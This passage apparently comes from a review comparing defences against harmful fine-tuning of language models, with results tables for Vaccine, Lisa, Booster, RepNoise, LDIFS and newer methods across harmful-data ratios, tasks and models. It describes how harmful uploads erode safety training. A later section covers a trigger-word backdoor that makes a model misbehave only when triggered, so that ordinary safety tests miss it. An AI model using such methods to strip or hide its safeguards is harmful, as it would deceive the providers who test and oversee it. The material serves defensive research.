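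Vaccine was safer than both VLGuard and EWC at p = 0.1 but less safe than either at p = 0.2. This kind of reversal would follow from the delay argument, but the evidence is weak. Each score comes from 500 test requests, which gives a sampling error of about plus or minus four points, so VLGuard's three-point lead at p = 0.2 could be chance. EWC's lead is larger, but its accuracy on the film reviews was only 80.6%, compared with 95.0% for Vaccine.

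A constant score as harmful data rises does not by itself show that a defence works well. EWC's score stayed constant, but its model was never safer than an undefended model trained on clean data.

At p = 0.1, ordinary safety training lowered this model's score by 22.4 points, from 77.6 to 55.2, and Vaccine lowered it by a further 7.0 points, to 48.2.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Vaccine's lead shrinks. They argue that very harmful uploads are less common because a provider's usual screening would catch them more easily. This argument is reasonable for the openly harmful examples in these tests, but less so for data that an attacker has disguised.

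Vaccine's accuracy rose from 92.6% on clean data to 95.0% at p = 0.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that the disturbances used in safety training slightly reduce accuracy on the customer's task, and that training on partly harmful data may remove this effect along with some of the protection.

The developers' results on other tasks suggest that the amount of training matters as well as the harmful ratio. Vaccine's lead was 10.0 points on SST-2, 11.0 on AGNEWS and 13.8 on AlpacaEval, but only 3.4 on GSM8K. For GSM8K, they used 5,000 examples and 50 epochs because the model needs longer to learn mathematics.

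### Lisa's test up to entirely harmful data

In the *Lisa* experiments, Huang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁵ and the adapter rank at 8, but used 5,000 examples. They also tested values of p up to 1, where every example in the upload is harmful.

| Harmful ratio | No defence | Vaccine | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 26.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.05 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
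| 0.2 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 53.0 | 43.6 |
| 0.5 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 44.4 |
| 0.7 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 1 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 44.1 |

Vaccine again starts ahead, by 8.0 points on clean data. The lead falls to 0.6 points with 5% harmful data, and the two models are indistinguishable at higher ratios.

Lisa has no advantage over the undefended model at p = 0, but its score rises much less as p increases. It rises by 8.7 points between p = 0 and p = 0.3 and then levels off at about 45, while the undefended model's levels off at about 53. Lisa's advantage still shrinks, from 12.5 points at p = 0.05 to 6.6–8.5 points at p = 0.7 and above.

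Lisa's lead was smaller when Huang and colleagues repeated part of this experiment for a test of data filtering, training undefended and Lisa models again without a filter. The lead was 8.9 points at p = 0.1 and 4.2 points at p = 1, so Lisa's advantage at very high ratios may be about half the size shown in the table.

Huang and colleagues concluded that "a pure alignment stage solution is not sufficient", because enough harmful data can overcome any amount of robustness built in beforehand. Their experiment is weak support for this, though the conclusion may well be right. They tested only one alignment-stage method, Vaccine, and it had already lost its advantage at 5%, the lowest harmful ratio they tried. Raising the ratio to 100% therefore couldn't show whether protection fails gradually.

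As the harmful ratio p rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the harmful score rose by 2.5 points with Lisa's proximal term alone, 4.6 with alternation alone, and 7.0 with full Lisa. The one-variable illustration suggested that a proximal term with a moving reference would only delay the damage. If the reference did move in the proximal-only version, the delay lasted longer than the run of about 20,000 steps, although accuracy on the reviews fell from 88.9% to 85.0% as the ratio rose.

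VLGuard did better than alternation alone, scoring 43.9 at p = 0.1 and 49.3 at p = 0.3. Huang and colleagues gave it 1,000 safe answers so that it would use as much computation as alternation. Mixing safe answers in with the customer's data seems to work better than using them in separate phases, at least without a proximal term. But VLGuard's lead over the undefended model also shrank, from 7.7 points to 4.3.

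Accuracy is harder to interpret at high ratios. At p = 0.7, the undefended model and the Lisa model both reached about 89% on the film reviews, while the Vaccine model reached only 67.8%. Vaccine's accuracy recovered to 82.1% at p = 0.9, even though there were fewer reviews to learn from, so the dip may be partly due to chance in a single run.

Accuracy at p = 1 means very little. The scores were 20.9% with no defence, 13.7% with Lisa and 0.1% with Vaccine, all far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. The models had seen no film reviews during the customer's run and probably didn't answer with only "positive" or "negative". In the repeat runs, Lisa scored higher than the undefended model, with 20.3% against 16.9%.

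### Booster's lower scores and faster rise

In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues returned to 1,000 examples and kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁵, but used an adapter of rank 32. *Booster* is the only one of the four papers that compares the Booster defence with the other defences.

| Harmful ratio | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
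| 0.05 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 25.5 |

Booster has by far the lowest score at every ratio above zero. Its score at p = 0.2 is about what an undefended model would get at p = 0.065, estimated by linear interpolation. In this setting, Booster therefore lets a provider tolerate roughly three times as much harmful data for the same score.

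But Booster's score rises more with each increase in p. It rises by 3.5 points from p = 0.05 to 0.1, by 5.9 from 0.1 to 0.15 and by 11.3 from 0.15 to 0.2. Lisa's score rises by 9.2, 7.5 and 7.9 points over the same steps. Booster's lead over Lisa peaks at 17.0 points at p = 0.15 and drops to 13.6 at p = 0.2. The experiment stops there, so it doesn't show whether Lisa would overtake Booster at a higher ratio.

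Huang and colleagues call the rise a "common weakness of the alignment-stage solutions". But a rising score alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of defence, because Lisa's score rose by 24.6 points between p = 0.05 and p = 0.2, while Booster's rose by 20.7.

Lisa and RepNoise may also have been at a disadvantage, Lisa because its proximal strength was very low (0.01) and RepNoise because the model lacked Meta's safety training. This comparison is better evidence that Booster works than that it beats well-tuned rivals.

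All the models here start with harmful scores below 2, whereas the undefended models in the other three papers score between 34.6 and 52.3 after training on clean data. The safe answers used for alignment probably explain much of the difference. *Booster* took them from the RepNoise data, in which a chat model had written refusals. The other papers used BeaverTails answers labelled safe, many of which may not be clear refusals.

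Training on so many refusals seems to have lowered the undefended model's accuracy on film reviews. It got only 81.5% right with clean data, compared with 93.1% when a tenth of the data was harmful. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary alignment had taught the model to refuse harmless requests too. Booster reached 92.9% on clean data, which they attribute to its penalty keeping training from focusing on the alignment loss alone.

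### Booster on other tasks and models

Across the four customer tasks, Booster's average harmful score of 14.6 was almost the same as Lisa's 15.0. The individual tasks differ much more:

| Customer's task | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| AGNEWS | 30.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 16.8 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K | 14.8 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
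| AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 36.5 | 43.4 | 14.3 | 36.7 |

On AlpacaEval, Booster lowered the harmful score by four points, while Lisa lowered it by more than 26. Lisa's answers were of somewhat lower quality, however. The judge preferred them to those of a reference model in 41.4% of cases, compared with 45.2% for Booster.

Booster may have done so badly on AlpacaEval because the run was so long. Huang and colleagues had only 700 examples for the task and trained on them for 100 epochs. With 70 harmful examples in the upload, the model trained on harmful answers 7,000 times, compared with 2,000 times for each of the other tasks at p = 0.1. That is also more than in any of Booster's runs on film reviews. The task itself could matter too, since AlpacaEval teaches the model to give full, helpful answers to open-ended requests, which is closer to complying with a harmful request than labelling a film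 review is. The experiment changed the task and the amount of harmful training together, so it can't separate their effects.

The GSM8K figures in this table probably come from runs with 5% harmful data, although the stated default is 10%. Both the harmful scores and the accuracies for the undefended model and RepNoise are identical to those at p = 0.05 in a fuller set of GSM8K runs:

| Harmful ratio, GSM8K | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | Lisa's accuracy | Booster's accuracy |
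|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 18.1 |
| 0.15 | 32.4 | 31.1 | 18.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| 0.2 | 40.0 | 34.9 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 17.7 |

On mathematics, Booster and Lisa are about equally safe. Their harmful scores are never more than three points apart, and both rise by about ten points over the range of harmful ratios, so Booster shows no sign here of weakening faster than Lisa. Booster is clearly better at the task itself, solving about 18% of the problems, compared with 12% for Lisa and 15.6% for the undefended model. Vaccine is the safest of all at a 5% ratio, but its harmful score then rises by 20 points and it again falls behind.

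Huang and colleagues also tested two newer models with 10% harmful data. Each cell below gives the harmful score on SST-2, then on GSM8K.

| Model | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.7 / 23.2 | 32.1 / 23.8 | 28.3 / 10.5 | 23.7 / 10.0 | 8.3 / 9.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3 / 26.4 | 63.6 / 26.2 | 45.0 / 18.0 | 30.8 / 6.2 | 11.2 / 2.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.5 / 37.9 | 33.9 / 25.4 | 16.8 / 10.2 | 9.5 / 4.4 | 1.6 / 4.9 |

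Booster also outperforms Lisa on film reviews with Gemma and Qwen. On GSM8K, it is ahead of Lisa on Gemma and level on Qwen, with better accuracy on both. So Booster's success at p = 0.1 isn't limited to Llama-2-7B. But the researchers didn't vary the harmful ratio for Gemma and Qwen, so it's unknown how quickly their harmful scores would rise with it.

### Antidote's harsher test

For *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues used 5,000 examples, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ (ten times the rate in the other papers) and an adapter of rank 256. They tested LDIFS but not Booster. The scores below come from the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2025, they again report that existing defences fail with a high learning rate or many epochs.

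| Harmful ratio | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.05 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 60.9 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.2 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| 0.5 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.8 |

After fine-tuning on clean data, models defended with RepNoise and Vaccine are safer than the undefended model by 9.9 and 7.5 points, respectively. Once 5% of the data is harmful, both are slightly less safe than the undefended model. Their scores barely change at higher percentages because they are already close to the maximum.

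Lisa and LDIFS still protect the model to some extent. Lisa does better at low ratios, but the two methods are level at p = 0.5. Between p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, Lisa's score rises by 11.2 points, and its lead over the undefended model falls from 15.8 points to 8.1. LDIFS's score rises by only 4.1 points, about as much as the undefended model's, and its lead stays between 7 and 10 points.

LDIFS's lead may be steadier because it applies its penalty to every harmful example in the upload, whereas Lisa's amount of safety training stays fixed as harmful examples increase. LDIFS is still not a strong defence, because the model it produced gave unsafe answers to more than two-thirds of harmful requests.

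RepNoise and Vaccine also fail under these conditions on tasks other than film reviews. Huang and colleagues found that, with a fifth of the data harmful, neither lowered the harmful score by more than half a point on AGNEWS, GSM8K or AlpacaEval, and both sometimes raised it. The results were similar on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, where the largest reduction was 1.8 points.

Lisa and LDIFS lowered the score in all these tests, but neither was consistently better. Lisa lowered it more on SST-2 and AlpacaEval, and LDIFS lowered it more on AGNEWS and GSM8K, where it also stopped the model from learning much mathematics. On film reviews, Lisa was better with Mistral-7B (65.3 against 69.5 for LDIFS), and LDIFS was better with Gemma-7B (72.7 against 75.4 for Lisa).

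### Why Vaccine works in one table and fails in another

How much a model trains on harmful data depends on the number of examples and epochs as well as the harmful ratio p. At p = 0.05, the model trained on 1,000 harmful answers in the *Vaccine* experiments and 5,000 in the *Lisa* experiments, counting repeats across epochs. The table gives this count for each paper.

| Experiment | Harmful repetitions at p = 0.05 | At the highest ratio | Learning rate |
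|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | 1,000 | 4,000 (p = 0.2) | 10⁻⁵ |
| *Booster*, film reviews | 1,000 | 4,000 (p = 0.2) | 10⁻⁵ |
| *Lisa* | 5,000 | 100,000 (p = 1) | 10⁻⁵ |
| *Antidote* | 5,000 | 50,000 (p = 0.5) | 10⁻⁴ |

The lowest harmful ratio in the *Lisa* experiments therefore involves more harmful training than the highest one in the *Vaccine* experiments. The two papers' results are consistent when ordered by number of repetitions, with Vaccine's lead over the undefended model shrinking as repetitions increase. In the *Vaccine* paper, the lead falls from 9.8 points at 1,000 repetitions to 7.0 at 2,000 and 3.4 at 4,000. In the *Lisa* paper, Vaccine leads by 0.6 points at 5,000 repetitions and trails by 1.1 at 10,000.

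The two papers used different amounts of safety training, so such a smooth fit is partly luck. But the *Lisa* paper alone shows the same pattern at p = 0.1, where Vaccine led by 10.1 points with 1,000 examples and had no lead with 5,000. Vaccine probably fails gradually, which would explain the apparent contradiction, because the *Vaccine* experiments measured it during the decline and the *Lisa* experiments measured it after the decline had finished.

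The *Antidote* experiments also start at 5,000 repetitions, with a learning rate ten times as high, so Vaccine's failure in them is unsurprising. The evidence on RepNoise is less clear because it gave little protection even in the milder *Booster* experiments, so heavy training alone can't explain its failure in the *Antidote* experiments.

### Separating level from slope

A defence's harmful score at a given ratio shows how safe the model is, and the slope of that score shows how fast safety declines as the ratio rises. Judging a defence also requires the undefended model's score. RepNoise has one of the flattest slopes in the *Antidote* table because its harmful score is already high at the low end of the range. Booster's harmful score rises between p = 0.05 and p = 0.2, but the undefended model's rises faster, so Booster's lead more than doubles, from 17.1 to 36.2 points.

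A fairer comparison is the share of the damage that a defence prevents. This is the defence's lead divided by the amount that harmful data raises the undefended model's score above its value on clean data. In the *Booster* experiments at p = 0.2, the undefended score rises from 1.3 to 61.7, or 60.4 points. Booster's lead is 36.2 points, so it prevents 60% of the damage. A negative share means that the defended model did worse than the undefended one.

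| Experiment | Defence | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lisa* | Vaccine | 4% | −6% | −6% | −4% (p = 1) |
| *Lisa* | Lisa | 86% | 67% | 55% | 47% (p = 1) |
| *Booster* | RepNoise | 6% | 5% | 10% | – |
| *Booster* | Vaccine | 48% | 17% | 11% | – |
| *Booster* | Lisa | 36% | 31% | 37% | – |
| *Booster* | Booster | 83% | 78% | 60% | – |
| *Antidote* | RepNoise | −10% | −2% | 6% | −9% (p = 0.5) |
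| *Antidote* | Vaccine | −14% | −4% | −8% | −6% (p = 0.5) |
| *Antidote* | Lisa | 65% | 53% | 41% | 29% (p = 0.5) |
| *Antidote* | LDIFS | 37% | 38% | 26% | 30% (p = 0.5) |

The *Vaccine* experiments are missing because the undefended score rose by only four points at p = 0.05. This is less than Vaccine's head start, so the calculation gives a share above 100%.

On this measure, Booster's protection weakens as the harmful ratio rises, as expected from the delay argument, but Lisa's weakens too. Between p = 0.05 and p = 0.2, Booster's share falls by 23 percentage points, while Lisa's falls by 31 in its own paper and by 24 in the *Antidote* experiments. Lisa's share holds steady only in the *Booster* experiments, where Lisa was weakly tuned and its share was low to begin with. A constraint during training evidently doesn't guarantee constant protection.

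The difference lies more in how much protection remains under heavy harmful training. Lisa still prevented 47% of the damage when the customer's data was entirely harmful, and Lisa and LDIFS each prevented about 30% in the harshest *Antidote* runs. Vaccine prevented none in either case. Booster is the only hardening method here that gave substantial protection to begin with, and none of these ratio experiments exposed it to more than 4,000 harmful repetitions. It compared less well with Lisa under heavier training in the same paper. With 2,500 film-review examples, a tenth of them harmful (5,000 repetitions), Booster was about level with Lisa, at 50.9 against 51.5, and in the AlpacaEval run (7,000 repetitions) Lisa did far better.

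The developers' choice of conditions also affects the rankings. In each paper's main ratio table, the method that the paper introduced had the lowest average harmful score, including Antidote, which averaged 60.9 against Lisa's 63.8. Researchers naturally publish methods that beat their earlier ones in the set-up they are using, so this needn't mean that anyone chose the settings to favour a new method. But Vaccine, which ranked best in its own paper, did no better than an undefended model on harmful data in two of the three later papers.

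## Comparisons by other groups on newer models

Booster's clear lead over Lisa comes from experiments by Booster's developers. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 use some of the five defences as baselines for a new method, mostly on newer models. Only one of them reran both Booster and Lisa, and Booster does much worse in it. In that paper, Lisa was safer than Booster on two models and about as safe on a third. But Lisa can also lose much of its protection as the harmful ratio rises. None of the four papers tests LDIFS.

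### Booster at harmful ratios above 0.2

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest of these comparisons. It covers Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and Lisa on Llama-2-7B, at harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2. However, all the baseline scores and accuracies match those in the *Booster* paper to the last digit, so they aren't an independent replication.

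Their comparison across customer tasks also repeats the *Booster* figures, including the GSM8K scores that probably come from runs with 5% harmful data. If so, the new method was tested on mathematics with twice as much harmful data (10%) as the methods it was compared with.

The new evidence is on Booster at higher ratios. Booster's developers stopped at p = 0.2, where its harmful score was 25.5. Hu and colleagues continued to p = 1 with the same number of examples, learning rate and adapter:

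| Harmful ratio | Booster's harmful score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.6 |
| 0.4 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 77.2 |
| 0.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.7 | 77.5 |
| 0.8 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 75.9 |
| 1 | 76.6 |

Booster's protection collapses between p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, as the delay argument predicts. This test didn't include an undefended model, but one reached 75.3 in the *Booster* experiments when trained on 2,500 examples. Booster therefore probably offers no protection from p = 0.5 upwards. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed above 91% up to p = 0.9. The test also didn't include Lisa, so it can't show whether Lisa would overtake Booster at these ratios.

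The source of the harmful data matters as well as its share. Hu and colleagues also attacked Booster with RealToxicityPrompts, which contains text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and AdvBench, which contains harmful instructions.

| Source of the harmful data | Booster's score at p = 0.1 | Booster's score at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 8.3 | 40.6 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 26.8 | 28.4 |
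| AdvBench | 18.2 | 19.5 |

At p = 0.1, the unfamiliar data did more damage than BeaverTails, the source of the harmful examples used to build Booster. Booster, like RepNoise, may protect best against data that resembles the provider's own. The reason tripling the share of unfamiliar data made so little difference is less clear, but those examples may have less in common with the test requests.

Hu and colleagues' own method, Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), acts during the customer's fine-tuning run. It trains the model on safe answers and the customer's examples together, and gives each customer example a weight. The safe answers keep the loss on harmful answers high. BDS lowers the weight of examples whose loss is above the weighted average and raises the weight of those whose loss is below it.

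BDS kept the harmful score between 1.1 and 1.8 at every harmful ratio p from 0 to 1. Because the weights it gives to examples add up to a fixed total, BDS can't reduce the influence of every example at once. At p = 1, where there are no harmless examples to favour, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe answers instead of 1,000 to make the defence more stable. A fine-tuning-stage defence therefore doesn't have to weaken as p rises, at least when harmful examples are as easy to distinguish from the rest as they are here.

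### Lisa, Booster and Vaccine on three newer models

Lu and colleagues, who developed the method that anchors the final hidden state, share no authors with the Georgia Tech papers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 1.1 7B on 1,000 examples, a mix of SST-2 film reviews and harmful BeaverTails answers. The harmful scores were:

| Model | Defence | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
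|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| | Vaccine | 58.7 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 69.2 |
| | Booster | 59.4 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| | Lisa | 52.0 | 52.5 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| | Vaccine (doubtful) | 54.8 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 69.2 |
| | Booster | 51.4 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| | Lisa | 26.3 | 28.6 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | None | 58.1 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
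| | Vaccine | 54.8 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| | Booster | 53.3 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| | Lisa | 51.6 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 58.7 |

Lisa is about seven points safer than Booster on Llama at every ratio, and 20 to 31 points safer on Qwen. On Gemma, they differ by at most 2.5 points. That gap is too small to show which is safer, because each score comes from 1,000 test requests and has a sampling error of about three points.

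Lisa's harmfulness scores are lower than Booster's, but they rise more as the share of harmful data grows. Between p = 0.05 and p = 0.3, they rise by 8.6 points on Llama and 18.7 on Qwen, compared with 7.9 and 14.0 for Booster. On Qwen, Lisa's lead over the undefended model shrinks from 40.2 points to 25.5. Booster and Vaccine offered less protection to begin with. On Llama, they were less than ten points safer than the undefended model even with 5% harmful data.

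Vaccine's Qwen scores probably contain a copying error. The scores at p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are identical to its Llama scores, and the remaining score, 54.8, matches its Gemma score at the same ratio. The paper also gives an average of 62.8 for both Qwen and Llama, but the four Qwen scores average 61.8. Booster's harmful score and accuracy on Qwen at p = 0.1 are also identical to its Llama results. Lisa's lead on Qwen doesn't depend on that entry, because Lisa is well ahead of Booster at the other three ratios.

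The ranking also changes with the customer's task. These are the harmful scores on Llama-3.1-8B with a tenth of the data harmful:

| Customer's task | No defence | Vaccine | Booster | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.8 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 52.5 |
| AGNEWS | 69.7 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K | 71.1 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 40.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 74.2 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 58.2 |

Booster beats Lisa only on AlpacaEval, but in the *Booster* experiments that was the task where it compared worst with Lisa. Lu and colleagues trained on AlpacaEval for 20 epochs instead of 100, which suggests that Booster's poor result in its own paper came more from the long training run than from the open-ended task.

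Lu and colleagues also tested a hidden attack in which the model misbehaves only when a request ends with a trigger word. Half of the harmful requests in the upload had the trigger and a harmful answer, and the other half had no trigger and a refusal. Without the trigger, every model, including the undefended one, had a harmful score of 3.2 or lower. With it, the undefended model scored 65.7, Vaccine 67.2, Booster 63.2 and Lisa 31.4. Hardening gave almost no protection against this attack. A provider that tested the model only with ordinary harmful requests wouldn't notice a problem.

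### Why Booster leads in its own paper and trails here

At p = 0.1 on film reviews, Booster scored 8.3 in its developers' tests on Llama-2-7B and 59.8 in Lu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The two groups used the same number of examples and epochs and the same learning rate for the customer's run, but other settings differed:

| Setting | *Booster* experiments | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
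| Batch size | 10 | 32 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | about 625 |
| LoRA rank | 32 | 16 |
| LoRA alpha | 4 | 16 |

The model family is unlikely to be the main cause. Booster's developers also tested it on Qwen2-7B, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-7B, and got a harmful score of 1.6 when 10% of the data was harmful. Lu and colleagues got 51.4 on Qwen2.5-7B with half as much harmful data.

However, the models may have started with different amounts of safety training. Lu and colleagues' undefended Llama solved 82.8% of the problems after fine-tuning on GSM8K, which suggests it was Meta's instruction-tuned version and already had safety training. The Booster paper used a Llama-2-7B without such training, so its recommended settings may not suit a model that has already learned to refuse.

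A harsher attack doesn't easily explain the gap either. An undefended model's score roughly measures how harsh an attack is, as long as the score is below its ceiling. Lu and colleagues' undefended Gemma scored 58.1 at p = 0.05, and Booster lowered this only to 53.3. In the *Booster* experiments, an undefended Gemma 2 9B scored 64.3, and Booster lowered this to 11.2. So Booster worked much better in the *Booster* experiments, even though the attack there did at least as much damage to an undefended model.

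The larger batch can't explain Booster's failure on its own, because it means fewer training steps, which should give the attack less time to work. The adapter's scaling could matter more. LoRA implementations normally multiply the adapter's correction by LoRA alpha divided by the rank. That multiplier is 4/32, or 0.125, in the *Booster* experiments and 16/16, or 1, in Lu and colleagues'. The same change in the adapter's weights therefore has about eight times as much effect on the model in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

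This could strengthen the attack, and it could also make Booster's simulated step too long. If that step of 0.1 moves only the adapter's weights, Lu and colleagues' multiplier would make it change the model about as much as a step of 0.8 in the original set-up. Huang and colleagues found that a step of 0.5 was already too long. Neither group varied the adapter while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is untested.

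The safety training may have differed too. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Booster's safety training. Lu and colleagues list a single rate of 10⁻⁵ for all methods and no separate rate for safety training. If they also used 10⁻⁵ for safety training, Booster's would have been far too weak. They also don't say how many harmful examples they used to build Booster, which failed in its developers' tests with 20 or fewer.

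Lisa, however, may have had better settings than in the *Booster* comparison. Lu and colleagues say they used the *Lisa* paper's settings, which would make the proximal strength 1 instead of 0.01. In the *Lisa* experiments, that increase lowered the harmful score by nine points. A drop of that size could explain all of Lisa's lead over Booster on Llama, but not its much larger lead on Qwen.

The published results therefore make some explanations less likely but do not identify the cause. A direct test would be to rerun Booster on one of Lu and colleagues' models, once with each group's adapter and safety-training settings.

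### Lisa in two more tests

Two further papers test Lisa but none of the hardening methods. Tiansheng Huang, who helped develop Lisa, co-wrote both, so they aren't fully independent.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on film reviews with a LoRA adapter of rank 8, for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, for 5 epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Both papers used 1,000 examples.

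| Harmful ratio | Gemma 3 4B, no defence | Gemma 3 4B, Lisa | Llama-3-8B, no defence | Llama-3-8B, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 15.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.05 | 34.9 | 13.1 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.8 |
| 0.15 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 25.8 | 15.5 |
| 0.2 | 54.1 | 43.3 | 28.0 | 14.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.8 | 44.5 | – | – |

The two groups used different classifiers, so scores can only be compared within each experiment. On Gemma, Lisa's score more than triples between p = 0.05 and p = 0.25, and its lead over the undefended model falls from 21.8 points to 9.3. On Llama, Lisa's score hardly changes between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. But the attack on Llama was much milder, since even the undefended model never scored above 28. Liu and colleagues report that Lisa's score reached 20.1 at p = 0.4.

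Yi and colleagues attribute Lisa's decline to conflicting gradients. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the customer's loss and the alignment loss. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. They found a similarity of 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 at p = 0.25 and −0.16 at p = 1. The conflict is small even when all the data is harmful, so the damage presumably builds up over many steps.

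Their method, SafeGrad, removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient. When the two gradients conflict, it replaces the customer's gradient g with

g′ = g − (g·a/‖a‖²)a

where a is the alignment gradient. For example, if a = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 2), then g′ = (0, 2). The part of g that opposed a is gone, and the part at right angles to it remains. SafeGrad then adds the alignment gradient and updates the weights. It also trains the model to match the aligned model's full set of next-word probabilities on harmful requests, instead of just one safe answer.

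SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 at all five ratios. At p = 0.2 it was 4.4, rising to 11.7 when the model trained on ordinary safe answers instead of the aligned model's probabilities. Simply mixing safe answers into the customer's data gave 32.7, and Lisa gave 43.3. Removing the conflict therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, and a fine-tuning-stage defence can avoid the rise seen in Lisa's score.

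Liu and colleagues' method, Surgery, also acts during the customer's run. It targets attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much each word draws on other words. Some heads concentrate on a single word more strongly for harmful answers than for refusals, and Surgery penalises that difference. Its harmful score was 8.8 at p = 0.05 and 9.3 at p = 0.2.

Liu and colleagues also tested Lisa on two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SorryBench. At p = 0.1, Lisa lowered the harmful score by about 8 points on each, compared with 12.8 points on BeaverTails.

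Lisa's results still vary widely between set-ups. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, the model scored 32.2 with Lisa, worse than the 27.3 it scored without a defence. In the *Booster* experiments, which used the same model family, task and harmful ratio, Lisa lowered the score from 26.4 to 6.2. Liu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version and trained all of its weights, so the two tests differ in more than Lisa's settings.

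### The problem of baselines that nobody retunes

Each of the four papers proposes its own method, and that method has the lowest average harmful score in the paper's main comparison across harmful ratios. Researchers have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for its rivals. Lu and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 200 for their method on Llama-3.1-8B, but used the published settings for Vaccine, Booster and Lisa. Their method worked well at any strength from 10 to 100, so careful tuning doesn't explain its success. The unequal tuning matters more for the ranking of the baselines, since Booster can fail completely with the wrong settings.

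Newer methods other than hardening can also lose their lead in later comparisons. In Yi and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B with film reviews, SafeGrad's harmful score averaged 2.9 across the harmful ratios, compared with 50.2 for Lisa. When Liu and colleagues tested the same model and task at p = 0.1, SafeGrad scored 16.1 and Lisa 18.7. On GSM8K, Lisa was safer, scoring 14.8 against SafeGrad's 18.5.

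Testing a defence with its published settings shows how well it works for a provider that adopts it as described. But a serious provider would tune the defence to its own model and test the result with attacks before release. A comparison for that provider should try the same number of settings for every method on the same model, then test the best version of each at harmful ratios not used in tuning.

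## Experiments that change the amount of training

Experiments that vary only the harmful ratio can't show whether the damage comes from the ratio or from the number of harmful examples, because the two rise together. Other experiments vary the size of the upload, the learning rate or the number of epochs. In most of them, more training weakened both hardened models and training constraints.

### The same number of harmful examples at different ratios

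In the *Booster* experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the harmful ratio with 1,000 examples, and separately varied the number of examples at a ratio of 0.1. Some runs from the two series contain equal numbers of harmful examples. Their harmful scores on SST-2 film reviews were:

| Harmful examples | Size of upload | Harmful ratio | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
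| 50 | 500 | 0.1 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
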